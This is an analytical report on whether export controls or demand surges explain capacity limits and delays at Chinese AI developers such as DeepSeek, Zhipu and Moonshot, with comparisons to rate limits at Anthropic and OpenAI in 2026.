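Some of that work was for serving. DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks with an early version of V4 to prepare its software, but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same opportunity, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek* cites a report in The Information, based on five people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also placed large orders for Huawei chips before the launch. DeepSeek may have waited a few weeks so that V4 would run well on those chips. That could explain a slip from March to April, but not a wait that began in early 2025.

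#### Which chips trained V4?

It is still unclear whether DeepSeek ever solved its training problem on Ascend. According to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026), DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. ChinaTalk concluded that the company still trained the model on Nvidia chips. An unnamed senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips in China, despite the export controls.

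DeepSeek may have trained V4 on both Huawei and Nvidia chips. Huawei said its processors were used in the training, but nobody outside the companies knows how much (Quartz, 2026). If they were used only a little, DeepSeek spent months moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and still needed Nvidia's for most of the work. If the American official was right, DeepSeek also had better chips than any it had acknowledged using for its service. But the US government had an interest in showing that Chinese companies were evading its rules, and it gave no public evidence.

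#### People, money and chips

Besides its hardware problems, DeepSeek had lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and others, according to a Chinese news report that ChinaTalk cites. It also had less money than its rivals. Insiders told 36Kr that DeepSeek had put off training a model that generates images and other media, mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. This is the most direct report that DeepSeek lacked training compute, but it explains why V4 handled only text, not why it was late.

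Gordon pointed out that Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu all released strong new models in early 2026. They faced the same export controls as DeepSeek, so the controls alone cannot explain why DeepSeek took longer. ChinaTalk attributes the difference to DeepSeek carrying more of the burden of proving that Chinese chips could work, while other companies relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. On this view, the delay resulted from both limited access to Nvidia chips and a choice DeepSeek made under political pressure.

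When V4 arrived, it was not obviously better than its best Chinese rivals, according to Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026). DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best American models. Liang may therefore have had good reason to be dissatisfied with earlier versions, and the extra time did not fully fix their shortcomings.

### The one public deadline

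DeepSeek missed one date it had announced itself, the mid-July target TechNode reported for V4's official release. V4-Flash came out on 31 July, about two weeks late, and V4-Pro came out about four weeks late.

Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that Flash had the same architecture as in April and that all its gains came from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of text. A new training run from scratch therefore did not cause the delay. A shortage of chips to serve the model is also an unconvincing explanation, because DeepSeek was already running the preview, and a refined version of the same design needs about as much computing power for each token. It would need more chips only if it attracted more users or produced longer answers.

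DeepSeek did not explain the delay when it released Pro. It described major improvements in the model's ability to work as an agent, so the most likely reason is that these took a few weeks longer than planned.

| Claimed cause | Who reported it | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Liang's dissatisfaction with R2 | The Information, via Reuters | Quality |
| Shortage of H20s for hosting R1 and R2 | The Information, via Reuters | Serving compute, mostly at other companies |
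| Failed R2 training on Ascend | Financial Times, via The Decoder | Software, with weaknesses in the chips themselves |
| Slow data labelling | Financial Times | Quality, since labelled data is used to refine a model |
| Moving V4's training software to Ascend | 36Kr, via ChinaTalk | Software |
| Disagreement about the direction of training | 36Kr, via ChinaTalk | Quality, through management |
| Postponed training for images and other media | 36Kr, via ChinaTalk | Training compute and money |
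| Months of tuning for Ascend | CCTV-affiliated account, via Bloomberg | Software, partly for serving |

A chip shortage may still have led to the software problems. If DeepSeek turned to Ascend because it could not get enough Nvidia chips, export controls were an indirect cause of the failed training. If it had enough and switched to please officials, Beijing's industrial policy was the more immediate cause. DeepSeek had some Nvidia chips, since it went back to using them, but it may not have had as many as it wanted.

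### Slower releases in late 2026

Caixin (财新网) reported on 17 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were turning to applications and other software built around their models to keep growing, as releases of new models slowed and computing power remained in short supply.

Chinese developers' model releases have not obviously slowed. Moonshot released K3 87 days after K2.6, and K3.1 Pro 100 days after that. By 21 August, four months after the V4 preview, DeepSeek had launched a model that handles more than text, and by late October it had updated Flash. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, less than a week after the Caixin article.

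The case for a slowdown is stronger for large new models. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November but was behind schedule, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). GLM-5.4, by contrast, builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. All else equal, a model four times as large takes about four times as much computation to train, so Zhipu might have needed longer even with plenty of chips.

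One of the two people attributed part of the delay to OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. More chips would not directly fix the resulting shortage of training data.

Restrictions on chips may cause the next delay. A US licensing rule that took effect on 19 November aims to limit Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule by then, but the same person said the rule could push its launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, if it lost all its computing power overseas, but it had not yet lost that access.

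The evidence about Tencent is better because the company spoke publicly. In November, it said its next model would be late and development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed US chip restrictions for delays across the industry.

Losing its overseas chips could make Moonshot's service worse or better for users. If Moonshot moves training to China, it may have to take computing power away from its chatbot and API. If it releases models less often instead, it will have fewer of the launch surges that overloaded its service in 2026.

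## What Chinese AI executives say about compute

Chinese AI executives were complaining about a lack of computing power before DeepSeek became famous, but most of them were talking about research and training, not serving users.

The best-known complaint comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a July 2024 interview with an offshoot of 36Kr. Asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, Liang said it had no short-term plans to. He said money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in ChinaTalk's translation. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) translates the same words as "it's the embargo on high-end chips".

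Liang was explaining why he didn't need investors, and he wanted the chips for research rather than to serve users. DeepSeek had no consumer app at the time, and he said in the same interview that selling cloud services was not its main goal. He estimated that Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. By that estimate they needed four times as much in total, so each missing chip did more harm.

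DeepSeek doesn't seem to have been badly short of chips that summer. Liang said any employee with an idea could use the training clusters at any time without approval. His worry about the bans probably had more to do with the larger models he wanted to train next.

### Liang's meeting with investors

Liang gave a much fuller account in 2026, in a four-hour online meeting with investors. The Low Down (2026) links the meeting to the funding round that DeepSeek closed in May. A record of the meeting leaked in late July, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed its authenticity when Yicai reported on it (Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*).

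The leaked record is probably genuine. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put research ahead of commercialisation, which is a central theme of the record. Liang was also reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The exact wording is less certain, because the English versions are unofficial translations of an unofficial transcript.

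By 2026 Liang had come to think that money mattered. He said the biggest gap with the United States was in resources, and blamed restrictions on buying chips and lower investment. DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), but he said that even spending all of it on computing power would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

He also said that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it previously had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025, unless most of those belonged to the hedge fund or never arrived. A stock that small would have given DeepSeek much less room to add chips to its service when it suspended top-ups.

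In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, an annotated translation by Wu (2026), Liang said DeepSeek was buying as many chips as it could at a reasonable price, but they were expensive and hard to find. He said the procurement department would have done an excellent job if it managed to spend 20 billion that year, presumably in yuan, which is at most 40% of what DeepSeek had just raised. DeepSeek was short of chips if it expected trouble spending its money on them, though it might have found more by paying above what Liang considered reasonable.

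He said much less about serving users. When they arrived in large numbers in early 2025, DeepSeek tried hard to serve them well but made no effort to keep them or make money from them. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products that year. This supports SemiAnalysis' argument that DeepSeek deliberately gave its users few chips, because a founder willing to close his chatbot would not have taken many chips from his researchers to keep it running.

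#### Huawei's chips

Liang said that Huawei's hardware and software had no serious problems and that the only obstacle was a shortage of production capacity, which he expected to last about three years. Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies.

He also said that four Huawei chips equal one from Nvidia but, as Wu points out, he didn't specify which chips or which task. If he meant Nvidia's H-series, the allocation was equivalent to about 4,000 of those chips, a fifth of the total he gave for DeepSeek. It would be equivalent to more H-series chips if he was comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's newest.

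Liang said that his larger competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presumably meant chips that US rules bar from sale to China. That would fit the American official's claim that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Liang also described difficulties other than a lack of chips. He said that time limited the supply of high-quality labelled training data, and that neither money nor chips would speed it up much. He also thought that China was spreading its resources thin across far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States had perhaps three. Export controls do not determine how many companies share China's chips.

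### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing with speakers from four of China's leading developers. A panel moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging.

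Lin then said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models. On his own side, he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged translation. When the moderator pressed him for a number, he put the odds at 20%, which he called already very optimistic.

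News reports made the summit sound more pessimistic than it was. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts Lin's estimate at less than 20% and says people at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly agreed. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) attributes the estimate to several leading figures. But in ChinaTalk's translation, only Lin gives a number, and Tencent's speaker says the probability is "actually quite high".

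It is unclear what Lin meant by "delivery". He may have meant answering requests from Alibaba Cloud's customers, or he may have included training models for them. In his own talk, he described building models of many sizes and types for different users, including one for phone manufacturers who found the existing ones too large or too small. In either case, customers came first and research got what was left, so his remark is direct evidence of a compute shortage for research, but not of a shortage for answering users' requests. Such evidence came in April, when Alibaba Cloud reportedly stopped selling its basic coding plan.

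Business Today connects Lin's remarks to US export controls, but in ChinaTalk's version he doesn't mention them. He also thought that Americans were more willing to take risks. He saw some advantage in being poor, because it forces engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together. He regretted missing a chance to do this in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked him what AI models would look like in three years, the time they needed to bring out a chip. He told them he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then.

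#### Yao, Tang and Yang

Tencent's speaker was Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher. He said a lack of computing power might "ultimately" become the bottleneck. In his view, China had enough electricity and infrastructure but needed to make more chips, which depended on lithography machines, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. It also needed better software for those chips and business customers willing to pay. He thought the central problem might be that too few people in China were willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Once others had shown that something worked, he said, Chinese teams could do it better with very few chips.

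Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap with American models might be widening, but he didn't blame this mainly on chips. He said that adding ever more computing power worked but was the "dumbest" way to improve a model, and that developers should look for ways to get more intelligence from each unit of investment. He also said that Lin was still busy with delivery work, and suggested that the government could help give people like Lin more time for research.

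Tang also said that Zhipu's coding API was getting a good amount of use. He didn't mention any difficulty serving those customers, but 11 days later Zhipu capped new sales of its coding plan, so an executive's silence about capacity doesn't show that a company has enough. When Zhipu launched GLM-5 in February, it warned of peak-hour limits on heavily loaded servers, which is clearer evidence about its ability to serve users than anything Tang said at the summit.

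Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, did not join the panel or offer odds. In a technical talk, he said a new training method had doubled how much Moonshot's models learned from each token of data. He also said a new model design ran 6 to 10 times faster on long tasks, which could let the same chips serve many more people using agents. Moonshot was clearly working hard to save computing power, but developers with plenty of chips also want cheaper models. Six months later, Moonshot was turning away new subscribers because demand for its K3 model had brought it close to capacity.

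### What Alibaba and Tencent told investors

Alibaba and Tencent have spoken more directly about customers on their earnings calls. In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with growth in customer orders. He added that its plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years might be too small.

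In May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had stockpiled enough advanced chips to train several more generations of models. But that November, Tencent said it would spend less that year than planned, and blamed the supply of AI chips. Lau said Tencent still had enough chips for its own products, but the shortage was holding back its cloud business.

In late 2025, Tencent was short of chips to rent to other companies, but its own users were not affected. This supports the idea that start-ups can struggle to rent chips even when large companies have enough for themselves. A year later, the shortage affected Tencent's own models too, and the company said its next one would be late.

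Alibaba's statement also served its interests, because telling shareholders that orders exceed capacity reassures them that heavy spending will pay off. Tencent's statement is more convincing because the company spent less than it had planned. Tencent could have cut spending for other reasons and blamed the chip supply, but it had little reason to do so when demand for its cloud services was growing.

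### Ren Zhengfei's case against worrying

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is the most prominent person to argue that China can manage without the best chips. In June 2025 he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's chips were one generation behind America's (Daily Sabah, *Huawei chips still 'one generation' behind US, founder says*). But he argued that Chinese companies could keep up by stacking several chips in one package (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*) and by linking large numbers of them in clusters.

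Clustering makes up for weak chips by using more of them, so it cannot make up for a shortage. At Liang's ratio of four to one, a service that needs 625 Nvidia chips would need 2,500 from Huawei, plus the space and electricity to run them. If Huawei cannot make enough chips, clustering uses up its output faster. Ren could therefore be right that Huawei's systems perform well, even if Chinese providers are short of capacity.

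Ren went further on 14 November 2025, predicting "a compute surplus, rather than a shortage as many have imagined", according to Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). He was answering a doctoral student who had asked about the shortage of computing resources in universities and how Huawei would cope with restrictions on its components. He reasoned that the industry could forecast how much computing power it would build, but not how much people would need.

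Ren was making a forecast for "the near future", not claiming that China already had enough chips, and he had called himself an amateur in AI earlier in the same meeting. A year later, DeepSeek was still telling free users that it lacked computing power. In 2026, Moonshot and Zhipu both had more demand than they had planned for, though an unexpected drop in demand could still prove Ren right.

Ren has acknowledged problems with Huawei's chips. At the November meeting he said that one chip Huawei had designed was still not ready for production after six or seven years. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 he had called American technology and tools "very good" and noted that competitors not under sanctions could still use them.

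### Motives and costs

All of these speakers had some reason to exaggerate or play down the shortage, so it helps to compare what they said with what their companies did.

| Statement | Mainly about | Possible motive | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, July 2024 | Research | Explaining why DeepSeek needed no investors | DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026 |
| Liang, 2026 investor meeting | Training | Explaining why DeepSeek was behind | DeepSeek warned of limited V4-Pro capacity in April and raised prices in August |
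| Lin, January 2026 | Delivery crowding out research | Explaining a lag, or asking for more chips for research | Alibaba's Qwen unit reportedly suspended non-essential work in February |
| Zhipu, February 2026 | Serving | Calming customers who had paid for GLM-5 | Zhipu had already capped sales, and later offered refunds |
| Alibaba, November 2025 | Serving cloud customers | Justifying heavy spending | Alibaba Cloud reportedly withdrew its basic coding plan in April 2026 |
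| Tencent, November 2025 | Serving cloud customers | Explaining lower spending | Tencent spent less than it had planned |
| Ren, 2025 | China's chips in general | Selling Huawei's chips and discouraging export controls | Huawei could not make enough chips, according to Liang |

Executives might talk about a shortage in the hope that Washington will relax its rules, but by 2026 seeking more foreign chips would have put them at odds with Beijing, which had ordered companies to buy domestic chips and told customs officers to block Nvidia's H200, according to Tom's Hardware. Yao wanted China to make more of its own chips and Liang called replacing foreign chips a historic opportunity, and neither was pleading for imports.

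A lack of chips is also a convenient excuse for being behind. Liang claimed that computing power explained every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications. As Wu points out, that goes too far, because more chips would not give a legal AI the right evidence or persuade a doctor to rely on an AI's answer. Liang's claim also leaves out the failed training run and staff disagreements that 36Kr reported at DeepSeek.

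Liang's comments are harder to explain as an attempt to attract investors. A founder seeking 50 billion yuan would not normally add that he may have trouble spending 20 billion of it on chips. He had little reason to invent this difficulty, since it makes DeepSeek's need for the money look less urgent.

Ren's obvious motive is to sell chips. That fits his claim that clusters make up for weaker chips, but not his forecast of a surplus, which gives customers a reason to delay their orders. The forecast makes more sense as an argument against export controls, since controls achieve little if the restricted product will soon be plentiful. His June interview ran on the paper's front page while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in London (Schneider, 2025, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*). However, telling the whole country that Huawei was a generation behind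 was unlikely to help it sell chips.

Some of the most useful remarks were made in private. On 26 January 2025, the day DeepSeek's service began to fail, dozens of Chinese researchers, investors and industry insiders concluded in a closed meeting that "no company has enough" computing power, ChinaTalk reported. They were discussing the industry's long-term needs, not that day's outage. Liang's comment about noncompliant chips was also private, and it could have exposed DeepSeek to further American restrictions.

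Zhipu took the clearest public risk when it apologized in February 2026, and its shares fell sharply afterward. The company said it was short of capacity but did not blame export controls. Of these executives, only Liang clearly blamed the controls, and he was talking mainly about research and training.

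## Demand surges and the comparison with American providers

When Zhipu and Moonshot limited sales in 2026, both blamed a rush of customers, and neither mentioned export controls. They may have been right, because demand for AI models grew so fast that a company free to buy any chip could also have run short. At least two American companies limited their customers that year for the same reason.

*China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot's K3 came close to the best American models at least six months sooner than many observers had expected, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moonshot knew before anyone else how good K3 was, but it could only guess how many people would want to use it.

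Such guesses can be very wrong. 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that traffic to MiniMax's M3.1 Flash on the marketplace OpenRouter rose by 461% in one week in November. A service that needed 625 chips before an increase of that size would need about 3,500 a week later.

### Growth in tokens and agents

OpenRouter's regularly published token counts are one of the few public records of this growth. The weekly totals below come from 刘 for both Novembers, the software-business site SaaStr for June, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) for September, and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) for October.

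| Week | Tokens processed on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 7.18 trillion |
| June 2026 | About 28 trillion |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 127 trillion |
| 5–11 October 2026 | 172 trillion |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 210 trillion |

The total grew about 29-fold in a year. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put OpenRouter's traffic for 2025, up to early December, at just over 100 trillion tokens. In the last full week of November 2026, the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 100 trillion on its own, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026). (That is a machine-written market brief, but its growth rate for Chinese models matches 刘's total for the week before.)

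Growing 29-fold in a year means doubling about every 11 weeks. When Anthropic announced a new agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it expected meaningful extra capacity within three months. A provider growing as fast as OpenRouter with a three-month lead time would have to order servers for about 2.3 times its current load to keep up.

One test for a chip shortage is whether trouble lasts longer than the days or weeks expected from a surge in demand. The test assumes that demand levels off. If demand keeps doubling, a company can go on rationing for many months even though it receives every chip it orders.

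Agents account for much of the growth. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that agent use was already rising. By August 2026, agents on OpenRouter were using almost five times as many tokens as people, and their use had grown about 14-fold since February, according to figures from the investment firm a16z summarised by PPC Land (2026). On those figures, total traffic would have grown about 4.4-fold in six months even if people's own use had stayed flat.

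### What the token counts leave out

These counts are a poor measure of the load on Chinese developers' own chips. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most-used models on OpenRouter in mid-July were all Chinese and open-weight. Other companies could therefore run them on their own hardware, and many did. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies serving models grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, with more than 20 offering some of the same models.

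Gordon reports that Airbnb, for example, said it ran Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. If an American company uses a DeepSeek model that way through OpenRouter, the traffic counts towards DeepSeek's total but puts no load on DeepSeek's servers.

The counts also miss most of the market. 刘 points out that they exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. SaaStr put OpenRouter's share of the world's inference at roughly 1% in June, so some of OpenRouter's growth may come from customers who moved there from elsewhere. Giveaways also add to the totals. Sinolytics, a research firm that follows China, attributes a one-week jump of about 150% to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia.

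DeepSeek began limiting free users on 15 November. Within two weeks, traffic to its V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter rose from 59.2 trillion tokens a week to 100 trillion. Either other companies handled most of the increase, or DeepSeek found capacity for paying developers at about the time it was telling free users it had none.

Tokens have also become cheaper to buy, and probably to produce. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold but spending grew only 7.6-fold, because the average price fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If serving costs fell as much as prices, the need for chips grew closer to 7.6-fold than 44-fold, though it grew by more than 7.6-fold if providers also accepted lower profits.

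More than 85% of the tokens that agents use are cheap cached ones, according to PPC Land, which is another reason to discount the larger number. But even 7.6-fold growth over those 45 weeks means doubling about every 15 weeks, which is hard for a company to keep up with when it waits three months for servers.

### How low prices add to the load

Chinese developers charge far less than American ones. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable and $0.87 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The extra use that a low price attracts depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises for each 1% cut in price.

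Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand just above one, using daily price differences between companies that hosted the same model. They concluded that price cuts would do little to increase total spending. Even an elasticity of one is a problem for a provider short of chips, because halving its price would double its load without raising its revenue.

EconoTimes gives much higher figures for OpenRouter as a whole in 2026, falling from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 by mid-November. The second-quarter figure probably overstates the effect of price, because the use of agents was growing quickly at the same time.

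Discounts on two OpenAI models show the effect of price on demand more clearly. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers 27 July to 14 August, when Terra cost 60% less and Luna, after the first three days, cost 90% less. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which OpenAI had launched on the same day as Terra and Luna but did not discount, rose only 1.1-fold. About three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, so a developer that undercuts its rivals can see its traffic surge even if total demand is flat.

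DeepSeek's 75% cut to V4-Pro's price in April falls between those two discounts. If its customers had responded the same way, V4-Pro's traffic would have grown at least fivefold. They may have responded less, because developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, and Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the discounts began. But even a much weaker response would help explain why DeepSeek was having trouble by the summer.

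Low prices also leave less money for servers. In mid-November V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, but it accounted for 5.2% of what customers spent on writing code, according to 刘. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22%.

### Anthropic's limits in spring 2026

Anthropic can buy any chip that Nvidia sells, and it still ran short of capacity. In its April announcement, it said its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also said consumer growth had made its service slower and less reliable, especially at peak hours. It had already reduced how much its Pro and Max subscribers could use Claude Code during those hours.

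On 4 April Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their allowances to run OpenClaw and other outside agent programs. (The Decoder (2026) gives the date as 5 April, but TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes a company email that gives 4 April.) Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that customers could still connect these programs to Claude if they paid by use, which cost some of them up to 50 times as much, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

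The Decoder reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. Cost is just as plausible. According to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's article on rationing, agent programs wasted so many tokens that serving them had become unprofitable. Capacity or cost could also explain why Alibaba Cloud withdrew its basic coding plan the same month.

Anthropic probably limited usage because it lacked capacity, since it relaxed the limits as soon as it had more chips. On 6 May it announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to the announcement as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The same day, Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, ended the peak-hour reductions and raised API limits for its Opus models.

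A week later, Anthropic announced that from 15 June it would bill the use of outside agents separately from the use of its own tools, according to Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with Claude. Anthropic did not restore its old rules for outside agents even after it had found more capacity, so cost was probably at least as important as capacity in that decision.

Complaints also continued, and by mid-June Anthropic was facing a lawsuit over the usage limits on its Max plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits*). The lawsuit is evidence that a customer was unhappy, but not that there was a new shortage.

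### OpenAI's limits and price cuts

The evidence about OpenAI is less detailed. In April Gordon reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had raised prices and limited use to cope with surging demand, and that Chinese developers had then done the same. That order is doubtful, since Zhipu had capped its sales in January. OpenAI's limits also cannot be matched with a particular Chinese episode without their dates or durations.

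By late July OpenAI was trying to attract more use. On 30 July it cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI said its Sol model had made the cuts possible by finding ways to balance server load and avoid unnecessary computation. Sol's price on OpenRouter fell by half on 17 August, the same day DeepSeek's higher peak prices took effect.

DeepSeek's price cut in April showed that a company can lower prices without having spare capacity, and Sol's discount may have applied only on OpenRouter. Still, OpenAI went from limiting use to encouraging it in less than four months. If this was mainly because of better software, access to chips did not set OpenAI apart from Chinese developers, who can also improve their software.

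### How the episodes compare

Zhipu is the closest match for Anthropic. Both sell coding subscriptions, had trouble at peak hours, and blamed rapid growth. The launches of R1 and K3 are less similar because demand for those models rose within days, while demand at Anthropic grew over several months.

| | Anthropic, spring 2026 | Zhipu, early 2026 | Moonshot, July 2026 | DeepSeek, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
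| **Trigger** | Months of fast growth, partly from agents | Launches of GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 | Launch of K3 | Launch of R1 |
| **Type of limit** | Lower peak-hour limits; no outside agents on subscriptions | Sales cut to 20%; new model released by tier | No new subscriptions | No API top-ups |
| **Duration** | Peak-hour limits ended on 6 May; start unclear | At least a month; end unclear | Between a few days and three months | 19 days |
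| **Recurrence** | Separate billing for outside agents from June | Refunds in April | Usage limits in October | Peak prices and limits on free users in 2026 |
| **User base** | Annualised revenue above $30 billion | $106 million in revenue in 2025 | Unknown | About 21 million app users |
| **How capacity was added** | SpaceX data centre; Amazon agreement | Appeal to chipmakers; result unknown | Company promised more; others hosted K3 | Better software; others hosted R1 |

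The data are too limited for a closer comparison. The user figures measure different things, and two of the four durations have no clear end. One would also need the number of requests each company turned away and the number of chips it was using at the time.

Anthropic was not subject to the export controls, but it still had unreliable service and limited its customers' use at peak hours. Similar rationing by a Chinese company is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the controls caused it.

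### Scale and speed of recovery

Companies with very different amounts of computing power can show the same signs of a shortage, because users notice only how far demand exceeds capacity. A service with 1,000 chips and enough demand to use 1,100 would have about as much trouble as one with a million chips and enough demand to use 1.1 million. Export controls could therefore limit a company to the smaller number of chips without making its queues any longer than an American rival's.

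Zhipu's revenue for all of 2025 was $106 million, according to Gordon, while Anthropic's was running at about $9 billion a year by the end of December, roughly 85 times as much. Claude's price per token is several times that of Zhipu's models, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

The gap in chips is also wide. If the leaked record of Liang's meeting with investors is accurate, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in spring 2026. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX alone covered 11 times as many, and some of those were newer and faster.

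A better test is how quickly a provider can relax its limits while demand is still growing, without raising prices or offering less. Either of those would reduce the load without adding chips. Anthropic doubled its coding limits 32 days after it cut off outside agents. DeepSeek reopened top-ups after only 19 days in February 2025, but much of the relief came from better software and other companies hosting its models. It recovered much more slowly in 2026, when it was still charging peak prices in late October and added limits for free users in November.

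Anthropic's fast recovery is only one case, and it depended on a rival AI developer having an entire data centre to rent out. A Chinese company that reserved its chips for research would also be slow to relax its limits, no matter how many chips it could buy.

Money is another possible reason for the difference. Anthropic had the revenue to rent a large data centre at short notice, and most Chinese start-ups did not. This explanation is weaker for DeepSeek, because Liang reportedly expected the company to have trouble spending the money it had raised.

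## Why Chinese providers cannot simply buy more chips

Anthropic ended its peak-hour limits in May 2026 by renting a data centre full of Nvidia chips. A Chinese provider could not have done the same in China. It needs an American export licence and Beijing's permission to import advanced Nvidia chips, and Nvidia must be willing to sell them. Huawei's chips need no American licence, but Huawei cannot make enough of them. For most of 2025 and 2026, a Chinese provider could rent American chips abroad, but that helped more with training than with serving users in China.

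### US rules from 2022 to early 2026

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022, when it barred chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which computed as fast as its flagship H100 but had slower links. In October 2023 the United States dropped the test for link speed and judged chips mainly by computing speed, which ended sales of the H800 to China. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's computing speed.

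In April 2025 the US government also stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for it. It changed its mind in July, and in August it began granting licences in return for 15% of the revenue. That December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made it possible for Chinese buyers to get the H200, a far better chip than the H20. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews each application individually instead of presuming denial. But the seller must certify that its exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. Its total shipments of a chip to China also cannot exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United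 States.

### Why the H20 is better at serving than it looks

The H20 computes more slowly than the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Ascend figures below come from the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025.

| Chip | Computing speed, trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
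| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
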